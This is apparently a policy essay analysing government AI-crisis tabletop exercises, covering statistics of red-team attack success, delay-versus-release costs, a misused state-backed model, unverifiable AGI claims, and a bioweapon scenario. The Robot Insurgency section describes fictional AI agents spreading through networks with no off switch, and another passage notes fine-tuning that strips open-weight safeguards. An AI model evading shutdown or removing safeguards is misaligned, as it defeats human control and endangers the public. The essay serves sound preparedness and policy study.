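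The two results might describe the same model behaviour. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will work 7.7% of the time. A company that tried 60 attacks once each would have a 55% chance of seeing none succeed, while a government team that tried 40 attacks eight times each would expect about three to succeed. Both results would be accurate, and the players would have to decide how persistent a real attacker is likely to be.

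The company's 60 runs may also provide less information than 60 independent runs would. Kaur warns that test prompts often come in families of near-copies, which tend to give similar results. If the prompts came in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, the standard correction would divide the number of runs by 1.9, leaving about 32. The company's upper bound would then be roughly 9%, making the government's 7.5% less surprising.

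### Who has to prove what

With results this close, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows how to build that burden into a statistical test. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, which stands unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. An auditor can presume that a system complies with a rule and look for proof that it doesn't, or presume that it breaks the rule and leave the developer to prove that it complies.

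Suppose the rule in the constructed example is that fewer than 5% of attacks may succeed. If the government has to prove a breach, it fails to do so, because a model with an attack success rate of exactly 5% would produce three or more successes in 40 runs about 32% of the time. The government's result is therefore weak evidence that the rate is above 5%.

If the company has to prove that it complies, its own test is just enough, because a 5% rate would produce 60 clean runs only 4.6% of the time. The government's test doesn't prove compliance, and neither do the two tests together, since three successes in 100 runs give an upper bound of about 7.6%. Combining the runs is fair only if both teams ran the same test. The players therefore have to decide whose runs count as well as who must prove what.

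The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies this reasoning in several proposals, including the safety cases of Buhl and colleagues. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked to continue the *Nuclear Tests* case. He reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, and the party threatening it holds most of the information, that party should carry the burden. The choice also affects what companies disclose, because if an auditor presumes compliance, a company can only hurt itself by handing over extra data.

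The main difficulty is that a developer may be unable to prove safety by testing when harms are rare. Kaur calculates how many clean runs a regulator would need to distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate, if it starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It would need 915 runs for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. When the rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean runs would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. A strict burden of proof would then amount to a ban unless the regulator accepted other kinds of evidence.

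Someone also has to decide how long the search for failures can go on. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test that starts from the assumption that the auditor will eventually find a failure. Seriously testing that assumption requires giving the auditor a set budget for the search, because without one, rejecting the assumption would mean waiting forever.

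An organiser can state in the legal briefing which side bears the burden of proof. Leaving this out may be more revealing, because two players can argue at length about a p-value without noticing that they disagree about who bears that burden.

### What each choice costs

Ministers who can't wait for proof can still compare the harm from each possible mistake. In the constructed example, let *q* be the probability that the flaw is real, meaning that users could reproduce the attack after release. A real flaw that reaches the public causes 100 units of harm, so releasing now causes 100*q* units on average.

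A 30-day delay itself costs 5 units. If the flaw is real, the testers have an 80% chance of finding it, and the company then spends 10 units fixing it. If they miss it, the harm costs 100 units. With *q* as the probability that the flaw is real, the average cost of delaying is 5 + *q*(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100), or 5 + 28*q*. This is lower than 100*q*, the average cost without a delay, whenever *q* is above 5/72, or about 7%.

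The players might also consider a six-day test, which costs only 1 unit but has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw. Its average cost is 1 + *q*(0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100), or 1 + 73*q*.

| Probability that the flaw is real | Release now | Six-day test | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 30.0 | 22.9 | 13.4 |

Releasing has the lowest expected loss when *q* is below about 4%, the six-day test does from there to about 9%, and the long delay does above that. A divided committee might well settle on the six-day test as a compromise, but when *q* is 30%, the test reduces the expected loss by less than half as much as the long delay would. If the test found nothing, *q* would fall only from 30% to 23%, so the players should still want the delay. Even after 30 days without a finding, *q* would be about 8%, and somebody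 could use the same formula to ask for another month.

A player who puts *q* at 15% and another who puts it at 60% should both choose the long delay, so they can stop arguing about the test results. They may need to argue instead about how bad a break-in would be. Officials who seem to disagree about the evidence may really disagree about this. If the harm is 20 units rather than 100, delay is better than immediate release only when *q* is above 62.5%. If it is 1,000, delay is better whenever *q* is above 0.6%.

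The formula also assumes that testers never report a flaw that isn't there, and it counts everything customers lose by waiting as 5 units. It is still useful in an exercise because players who disagree with it have to say which number they object to.

### Counsel's doubt

By this point the group may be close to ordering a 30-day delay. With half an hour left, the organiser introduces one more inject, in which the department's counsel has reread the statute and doubts that the government has the power to impose any delay at all. Counsel should only express doubt, because a firm no would end the discussion too quickly. The six-day test runs into the same problem, because if it starts on Wednesday it will finish on Tuesday, a day after the launch, and the company would have to agree to wait.

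The players can include the legal doubt in the formula. Let *a* be the chance that an order would hold, and suppose that the company releases the model on Monday if it doesn't. At a *q* of 30%, the average loss from ordering the long delay is 30 − 16.6*a*. If the company would voluntarily accept the weaker six-day test, which has an average loss of 22.9, the test is the better choice when *a* is below about 43%.

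After that, more arithmetic doesn't help the players. The formula assigns no cost to a failed order, so giving the order looks better than doing nothing, however unlikely it is to hold. But a minister can't sign an order she believes is unlawful just because its expected cost is low. The players have calculated a cost of 13.4 for a delay and 30 for a release, and perhaps nobody disputes those figures any more. They still don't know whether another minister has the power, who would sign, what a court might do on Friday, or whether the company would wait if asked.

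Further tests of the model would not settle any of this. The scientific adviser, who has probably talked the most, has little to add, and the lawyer may have hardly spoken. Observers should note how long the group discusses *q* before it consults the lawyer, and whether anyone thinks to call the company.

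## European officials and a misused state-backed model

The officials in RAND's European exercises had a good reason to call the company, because in the scenario their own government had helped fund it. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held one session with policymakers in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Most of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, so the European sessions are better evidence of what officials would worry about.

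The organisers based the scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio of Mila. They wanted to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks, so some of the priorities Shamir and colleagues published in July 2026 may reflect what the organisers had just taught the players.

### A company the government had backed

In turn 1, criminals are using a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The cabinet has to decide what to do about the attacks and the company.

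The attacks are believable now that news outlets carry stories such as Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The company is less realistic, because European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Shamir also worked on that study, so the organisers presumably knew they were giving the players an unusually strong position. If a European government found criminals using a frontier model today, it would probably be dealing with an American company that it doesn't fund.

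The cabinet could press FlowGPT's developer to look for criminals among its customers, block the most dangerous requests or take the model offline. But the government had treated the company as a national champion, a firm the state supports to make the country strong in an industry. Acting against the company's interests would mean admitting a failure of governance. It would also hurt the government politically and economically, because the company was a strategic asset. In a real cabinet, the minister responsible for proposing the suspension might also have announced the company's funding.

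The French company Mistral, often considered Europe's leading developer of AI models, is in a somewhat similar position because the state holds an indirect stake in it. According to the French public institution Caisse des Dépôts, the state investment bank Bpifrance took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round, which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led. *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive denied in November 2026 that the company was President Macron's "personal project". The similarity is limited to state support, since FlowGPT's misuse is fictional. Still, if people associate a company with a president, a minister who suspends its model may seem to be criticising the president too.

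RAND's summary presents the findings of the three sessions together, so it doesn't show whether the French players found this harder than the Germans or the Dutch did.

State support can also make a company easier to supervise. The players depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and one priority that came out of the sessions was a structured flow of information between developers and government. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to get it.

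If a grant agreement already requires the company to hand over its test results and misuse records within a day of a serious incident, officials only have to invoke that clause. Without that clause, they would have to threaten to withdraw the money during the crisis, and the company might reasonably doubt that the government would damage its own investment.

The players were officials imagining a politician's embarrassment, and none of them risked losing a seat. Real ministers might protect the company for longer, or turn against it sooner if blaming it looked like the best way to avoid blame themselves.

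### Judging the danger without the developer

The cabinet could not be sure how dangerous FlowGPT was. It had no trustworthy way to assess the risks itself and relied on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might have been biased. Independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks therefore became another priority.

Britain already has such capacity. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public over fears about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The institute has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). France has set up a similar institute.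 Germany's National Security Council announced one in June 2026, according to *Getting frontier access* by the blogger Simon Grimm.

An institute also needs access to the models. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, from the think tank CEPA, describes a deadlock in which companies can cite the risk of EU regulation as a reason to restrict access, and Washington can cite national security as a reason to keep it restricted. A cabinet would have a much better chance of getting access from a company it had funded, so the exercise may have made independent testing look easier to arrange than it would be with a foreign model.

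Testing would also answer only part of the cabinet's question. It could show whether FlowGPT is able to break into a hospital's network, but not how many criminals are using it, whom they are attacking, or whether they would have managed without it. For that, officials need the developer's records, or reports from victims and the police. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), less is known about how people actually misuse AI than about what models can do, because structured international reporting on misuse has lagged behind. It has proposed a shared effort to map such misuse and brief governments on it.

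Governments have some sources of their own. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that deliberately fed propaganda into the material used to train chatbots. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered it without data from the AI systems themselves. A cabinet facing FlowGPT could ask its police and intelligence services what they had seen and compare that with the developer's account.

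### When attacks become a national crisis

The players disagreed about when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. Without clear triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted escalation thresholds, which are conditions agreed in advance for passing a matter to a higher authority.

Such a threshold is difficult to write because AI can make attacks far more common without making any single attack look unusual. A hospital that has lost its patient records to ransomware looks much the same whether or not the criminals used FlowGPT. Hakmeh (2026) observes in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that AI has made it easier to become an attacker, but that most attacks on Europe still exploit old weaknesses.

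A government could convene the cabinet once a set number of services have been disrupted, which officials can count quickly. But the count wouldn't show that the attacks involved the same model, which is the reason to involve the developer. Requiring proof that the attackers used AI might delay the meeting by weeks. It would probably be better to base the meeting on the number of disrupted services and have investigators start looking for a common tool well before then.

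A ministry can test a draft threshold on past cases before relying on it. *Designing escalation criteria* does this with ten incidents. Its criteria call for escalating an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and treat a military targeting case as out of scope. Such a test shows whether a threshold catches the right cases, but the FlowGPT sessions don't show whether having one would have led the players to a better decision as well as a faster one.

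The players also had trouble deciding what to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. If the officials were describing their real agencies, as seems likely, this gap may be the exercise's most dependable finding, because it doesn't depend on anything invented about FlowGPT. Shamir and colleagues list systematic cyberdefence reviews among the priorities. The weaknesses Hakmeh describes make such a review worthwhile even if AI-enabled attacks grow more slowly than the scenario assumed. Smith and colleagues report that the American players in Robot Insurgency, who faced AI agents that nobody controlled, also gave priority to making infrastructure more resilient.

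On 10 and 11 June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in a European exercise simulating attacks on ports, ships and railways, which Digital Watch describes in *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). They practised keeping essential services running while attackers halted cargo and stranded cross-border trains. The FlowGPT players also had to consider the tool behind the attacks, and so decide how to treat its maker.

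### A rival that nobody can switch off

In turn 2, an open-weight model appears that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. An open-weight model that matches the best American systems might still seem implausible, but a European champion would have a smaller lead over open-weight models.

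Because of the rival, officials can no longer make most of the decisions that were available in turn 1. The comparison below applies the technical differences described in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) to the scenario and assumes that FlowGPT runs on its developer's servers, as the story implies.

| What the cabinet might want | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
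|---|---|---|
| Close criminals' accounts | The developer can do this | People who run their own copies have no accounts |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can monitor requests | Nobody can monitor all the copies |
| Strengthen the safeguards | The developer can do so for every customer | Users can keep the old version or remove the safeguards |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but copies remain |
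| Protect likely targets | Possible | Possible |

Users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Several people may modify a model and pass it on in turn, often in different countries, so it can be hard to work out who is responsible for the version a criminal used. The cabinet could still ask websites to stop hosting the rival and cloud companies to stop running it. That might stop careless criminals, but a determined group would need only one copy to keep using it.

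The new model also changes how the players see their earlier decision. If their cabinet suspended FlowGPT, it has already suffered the political consequences, and the criminals can now switch to the rival while honest customers go without. If it spared the company, it may feel vindicated, but it didn't know that the rival was coming, and a suspension could have prevented attacks in the meantime.

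The effect of a suspension depends on how soon a substitute appears and what the government does in the meantime. Even two weeks would be valuable if hospitals and water companies used them to fix their worst weaknesses. So in turn 1, before deciding to suspend the model, the cabinet should plan how it would use the time gained.

The players' ideas for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting FlowGPT does little once criminals have an equally capable model, but simulated attacks still show defenders which weaknesses to fix first, and FlowGPT might be one of the best tools for carrying them out. The government could therefore have a reason in turn 2 to restore a model it had suspended in turn 1. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, recommend that the EU invest in AI defences and reduce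 its dependence on American frontier models, which would strengthen the argument for keeping a European one running. The company would certainly make that argument, and the cabinet would need a way to check whether it was true.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for reliable ways to make open-weight models unlearn dangerous abilities, and for tools to trace harmful models in circulation. It also acknowledges that governments can't rely on prevention alone after a release. Unlearning has to happen before people download the model, so it would come too late for the cabinet in turn 2, but tracing might help investigators.

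The best chance to control an open-weight model therefore comes before its release, but the government able to act then may not be the one whose hospitals are harmed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a rigorous risk assessment should determine how openly a developer can release a model, but finds no commonly adopted standards for making that decision. It also urges government agencies to plan for models from other countries and to run exercises on open-weight misuse, which is roughly what the players faced in turn 2.

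### Whom to tell

With the rival model in circulation, the players needed help from other countries and had to decide whether to keep intelligence about the attacks within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group can exchange sensitive details with less risk of a leak. But criminals can use an open-weight model against any country, and an otherwise hostile state may still want to protect its hospitals from them. A government could perhaps tell everyone which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, and tell only its allies how it found out.

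International negotiations were too slow for the crisis, so the priorities include multilateral frameworks that governments can activate quickly. The players in each session all belonged to one cabinet, so this finding probably reflects their experience of international negotiations more than anything the organisers could time. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because senior officials are likely to know how long governments take to agree a text.

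At home, the players found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad warning or say nothing. A hospital's IT manager can act on a message that names the software to update urgently, while a general announcement that criminals are using AI may frighten patients without telling the manager what to do. A government that hasn't reviewed its infrastructure would struggle to follow this advice because it wouldn't know which organisations are most exposed.

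Shamir and colleagues refer to six issues that dominated all three sessions but list seven. One is how to use the crisis to drive institutional change, since it brought attention, resources and political will that could support lasting preparations. Officials may well be right that money is easier to get after an attack, but most of their priorities, such as the infrastructure reviews and the agreed thresholds, would have been most useful before the attacks began.

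### The earlier decision about FlowGPT

Criminals were already exploiting FlowGPT when the players first heard of it, so the sessions couldn't test decisions made before release. The players also didn't have to decide whether to back the company, although that decision caused much of their trouble.

An organiser could start the same scenario a year earlier. The company would ask for public money and permission to use the government's name at the launch, and officials would have to decide which tests and reporting duties to demand in return. Officials would have the most leverage at this point, though they would have less evidence than later that they needed to use it.

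Turn 2 could then take place just before the launch. The company might argue that a delay would achieve nothing because someone else will soon publish an equally capable open-weight model. That would have been correct in the FlowGPT scenario, but officials at this point would have to decide whether to believe a company that has a lot to gain from saying it.

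## American officials facing unverified claims, rogue agents and an engineered virus

In Two Moonshots, one of the scenarios in RAND's American series, an AI developer tells Washington that it has reached AGI and wants direct public support. The American players have to decide whether to back a champion, and they have only the company's word for what it has built. The European officials played a government that had already backed its champion.

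Girven counted 52 sessions by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. Four of RAND's after-action reports on the series, called Infinite Potential, cover 46 runs: six of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency, ten of Viral Uplift, and 26 across two scenarios about the economy and society. Girven also listed a scenario called Cyber Surprise among those awaiting a report but didn't describe its plot.

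### A company says it has reached AGI

In turn 1 of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading US company asks for government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

Each turn contains a technical claim that the players can't check for themselves. A twelve-month deadline makes sense only if AGI is about a year's work away, given enough money. If it isn't, China may waste its $200 billion, and an American crash programme to match it could waste as much. In turn 2, the party making the claim also stands to gain from being believed. Predd and colleagues report that players needed to judge whether such claims were true and wanted the government to understand frontier AI, at home and abroad,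 well enough to do so.

The company's incentives are the reverse of those in the power-grid case, because a developer that wants public money gains by making its model look as capable as possible, whereas one that wants permission to release a model gains by showing that it can't do much harm. A claim of high capability is easier to check in one respect, since officials can ask for a demonstration.

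But a demonstration would show only that the system had passed the company's threshold. Whether that amounts to AGI depends on the definition. The common definition is matching people at every intellectual task, but Smith and colleagues also mention definitions that put more weight on whether an AI could rapidly become superhuman.

A real version of this claim came in September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or named a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with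 the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In a committee meeting, two advisers could correctly quote different scores, and someone would have to explain the difference before the committee could decide which score mattered.

### How much time the players thought they had

The players also had to consider what would happen if China got to AGI before an American company did. A lead of a few months matters a great deal if AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, but much less if a rival can catch up within a year and lose little by the delay. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this affected how seriously they took options that might help American developers but make the relationship with China less stable in a crisis.

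Players also weighed the dangers differently. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Better testing wouldn't have settled this disagreement, because two players who were both certain that the company had built AGI could still differ over whether to find it more electricity or contact Beijing.

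The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Suppose one player imagines a system that will soon improve itself far beyond human ability, and another imagines software that can do the work of a good analyst. The first may think the government has weeks, while the second may think it has years because organisations are slow to change how they work. They could argue about the deadline for most of the session before noticing that they meant different things by AGI.

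The players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its traditional processes. Consulting every department, approving a power plant or clearing a company's staff to see secret data can take longer than the lead the government is trying to protect.

However, this argument for haste works only if the company's claim is true, the advantage would last, and government help would make a real difference. Suppose a player gives the first condition a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. The argument then has about a 34% chance of being right. That may still justify moving fast if the stakes are high enough, but the president should know that it is a gamble. Skipping the usual processes also removes the step where someone would normally check the company's claim, when the government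 most needs that check.

Players debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Secret data is much harder to take back than a subsidy once a company has trained a model on it.

A committee unsure about the claim could start with help that would be worthwhile even if the claim were false, such as protecting the company against theft, and offer more as testers confirmed what the system could do. The players wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI developers, which could set out these stages before anyone asked for money. Otherwise the committee would have to negotiate them with a company that says it has only months to spare.

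### An attack with no known author

The players in Robot Insurgency begin with less information, because nobody has told them anything about an AI model. They know about the attacks and the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible.

Four groups played the scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Seventeen players had government experience, seven as principals (senior decision-makers) and ten as staff. Of the 33 analysts, 18 were senior and 15 junior. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, and several were military officers. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration.

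All four groups discussed who was responsible, because almost everything they wanted to do depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

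The players got round some of this by looking for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but the term means only that the options don't depend on who the attacker is. Isolating a data centre also cuts off its customers, so choosing the wrong one might be a serious mistake.

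Every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming and how bad they might be. Players said that not knowing would push them towards a more aggressive response and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Although not knowing who attacked is a reason to wait, a committee that fears another attack could easily act forcefully against the wrong party. For this reason, players in every group suggested investing in faster ways to trace attacks carried out with AI.

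In the exercise, the players get the correct answer a week later in the story. A real committee might get a provisional answer after a month, with one intelligence agency dissenting. The players' wish for faster tracing is reasonable, but the scenario can't show how they would act on an answer that was only 70% likely to be right.

### Switching off the right machines

Every group wanted a shutdown, but one obstacle was that nobody at the table knew which machines were where. The players also weren't sure which infrastructure most needed defending, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers whole sectors, such as water, and doesn't show which pumping station to disconnect first.

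A targeted shutdown would require a record of the machines in use, and perhaps also manual backups and the shutdown switches that two groups discussed. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, presumably because an agent that controls a robot's software could also disable a software switch. The players expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects and asked for more detail about these before choosing.

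Unlike FlowGPT, which its developer could have switched off, the AI agents in Robot Insurgency were spreading through networks worldwide by turn 2 and had no off switch. The American players were therefore in much the same position as the Europeans facing the open-weight rival, except that no criminals were directing these agents.

In turn 2, all four groups wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) later examined high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools as extreme measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly and alone. A pulse could also disable the power and water systems that the players had tried to protect in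 turn 1, so a committee would need to know the side effects before presenting this option to a president.

All four groups also recommended responses that relied on coordinating companies, other countries and civil society on a large scale. Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The other three groups planned responses that depended on calls they might not have been able to make. Recognizing this problem required no special expertise, and it might have come up in every group if the exercise had made players place a call, or at least say which line they would use.

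Two of the groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players thought the threat was serious enough for a kind of civil defence, in which the public might even destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the matter, but both wanted a plan for talking to the public. If a government announces that AI agents have taken over factories without saying what people should do about robots at home, some people may decide for themselves.

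In turn 2, players in every group considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. These requests are compatible, as rivals often keep a hotline. But the committee would have to send both messages within the same few days, and it would help if people in Beijing already knew which office handled cooperation and which handled deterrence.

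### Studying an AI in the middle of a crisis

The players wanted a way to quickly study an AI model, find out who had made or owned it, and work out whether the attack was deliberate. Intent mattered because a state whose experiment had escaped might share what it knew about the agents, while a state that had sent them probably wouldn't.

Players were unsure who should do this work. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI developers. Others suggested an internal government team. Either way, investigators would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing there. Some players also wanted to capture versions of the model for analysis, which would take considerable hacking skill.

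The agents in turn 2 didn't communicate, and players asked for a psychological analysis of what such an agent might want, to help them communicate with it. The request makes sense within the story, but the organisers had left the agents' motives unknown, so players couldn't have learned them by asking questions. A future session could give one group an analysis of the agents' aims and see whether its advice improved.

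Smith and colleagues name three priorities from these sessions: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Their seven key issues do not include whether a developer should be allowed to keep offering the model behind the agents, perhaps because the players had more urgent problems. But if investigators had traced the agents to a commercial model with millions of customers, the committee would have needed to decide this within hours, and the company's lawyers would surely have wanted an answer too.

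### Restrict the models or pursue the people

Restricting models did come up in Viral Uplift, in which an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the 119 participants included senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

Players disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. They also had to judge whether AI was a "force multiplier" that strengthens existing biological threats or a "game changer" that creates a different situation. These two questions are closely connected, as an example with invented numbers can show.

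Suppose 2,000 specialists could already attempt to make a dangerous virus, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 20 to 60, but an intelligence service able to watch 2,000 people could still watch everyone who might succeed. Now suppose AI also gives 200,000 other people a 0.1% chance each. If they all tried too, they would add 200 expected successes, and a service that watched only the specialists would miss about 77% of the total. Restricting the models then looks much more attractive, because no service can watch 202,000 people closely.

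Players who disagreed about restrictions may therefore have disagreed about how much the AI helped a beginner. Evaluations can provide some evidence on that, for instance by comparing what beginners can do with and without a model. They can't show how many people would try, which is a matter for intelligence agencies. A committee advised by both evaluators and intelligence analysts would still need someone to combine their answers.

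Both policies have gaps in this scenario. If the model is open-weight, restricting it won't affect the copies people already have. Monitoring hostile groups might miss people who never intended to start a pandemic but lost control of what they had made. The virus is already spreading by the time the players meet, so either policy could help prevent the next pandemic but wouldn't stop this one.

Another key issue was the tension between security and progress in science and commerce. This would be especially awkward during a pandemic, when vaccine researchers might be using the same models that the committee wants to restrict. The government could limit access to approved laboratories, but someone would have to vet them during the emergency, and each day of vetting would delay work on the vaccine.

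The players also had to consider thresholds for escalation and deterrence. The FlowGPT players wanted thresholds for treating attacks as a national crisis. In Viral Uplift, a global pandemic is clearly a crisis, and the harder question is what a state would have to do before the United States threatened it. A threat may deter a government from building a weapon, but it can't deter an accident and might lead a state to conceal one.

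Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Officials can use these without knowing who made a virus or whether AI was involved, and they would also detect natural outbreaks, so they are a good investment whichever side is right about restrictions. For the same reason, the players' choice is less informative about AI policy, since a committee could recommend surveillance unanimously and remain just as divided over the models. Shenk and colleagues also mention monitoring the spread of weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. These would also mostly help the government find out what people were doing, and wouldn't restrict a model.

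According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible and that the government would need to pursue both approaches. That is sensible, but a government with limited staff and political attention would still have to decide which to do first.

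### When no single model is to blame

RAND's Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios concern harm that could come from many AI systems at once, rather than from a single source such as a virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) describes 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The paper's main conclusion is that such disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

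Withdrawing a model would be a poor remedy for these job losses. If a thousand companies have replaced staff using several competing models, suspending one model mostly sends its customers to the others. The problem would also be hard to see in the kind of safety case developers have sketched, which might cover the risk of a thousand deaths but leave out a million redundancies. A minister could correctly approve every model by that standard and still face the crisis in these games.

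Some of the help would have to come from outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which combines observations from five RAND tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review, recommends that employers, unions and community organisations plan for workforce changes and help people retrain. It also suggests that large buyers, investors and insurers include safety in their terms, so that a developer with poor safety practices would find it harder to sell its products or raise money.

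Several recommendations from Cibralic and colleagues would also have helped the Robot Insurgency players. They propose that developers, cloud providers and companies using AI in high-risk ways have a separate AI risk team and a formal process for escalating problems. A committee in a crisis would then know whom to contact at each company. Smaller companies could name an executive responsible for AI, list the ways they use it, and give people a way to override it in important applications. If enough companies kept such lists, officials could use them to start looking for machines to shut down.

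Cibralic and colleagues also suggest that frontier developers document safety cases, which leaves open who in government would rule on them.

### What recurs, and what the players decided about models

Girven found that players across the Two Moonshots runs needed credible technical verification, workable arrangements with AI companies, rapid threat analysis and the ability to act quickly. Players in Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift had somewhat similar needs, although they faced very different emergencies.

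| Scenario | What the players had to judge | What they asked for | Closest they came to a decision about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether the claims about AGI were true | Quick technical assessment | Whether to support the developer |
| Robot Insurgency | Who or what was behind the attack | Rapid tracing and model analysis | Whether to build and use new AI for defence |
| Viral Uplift | How much AI adds to biological threats | Surveillance and early warning | Whether to restrict AI models |

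The similarity is partly a result of the design, since people usually ask for whatever a story leaves out. Two Moonshots gave players a claim without proof, and they asked for a way to verify it. When Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity, players wanted a way to discover it. Their expectation that they would need private companies for so much of the work is more telling, because the organisers could have given the government all the experts it needed but chose to stay close to reality.

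Better information would probably have united the Robot Insurgency groups, whose members differed mainly over who had attacked. But some of the disagreement in Two Moonshots was about whether China or AI itself was the greater danger, and even excellent testing of the system wouldn't have settled that.

Viral Uplift came closest to a decision about deployment, because restricting access to models was one of the main options. But a general policy of restriction is easier to support than a ruling on a particular model when its developer objects, customers have already paid for it and there is evidence that rival models are no safer.

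In Robot Insurgency, at least some players in every group argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks carried out with AI. They wanted a playbook for quickly developing and deploying such systems. Someone would then have to decide within days whether to approve a powerful new system, during a crisis caused by AI agents that nobody could control. The committee would be under intense pressure to approve it, but would also have good reason to be more careful than usual.

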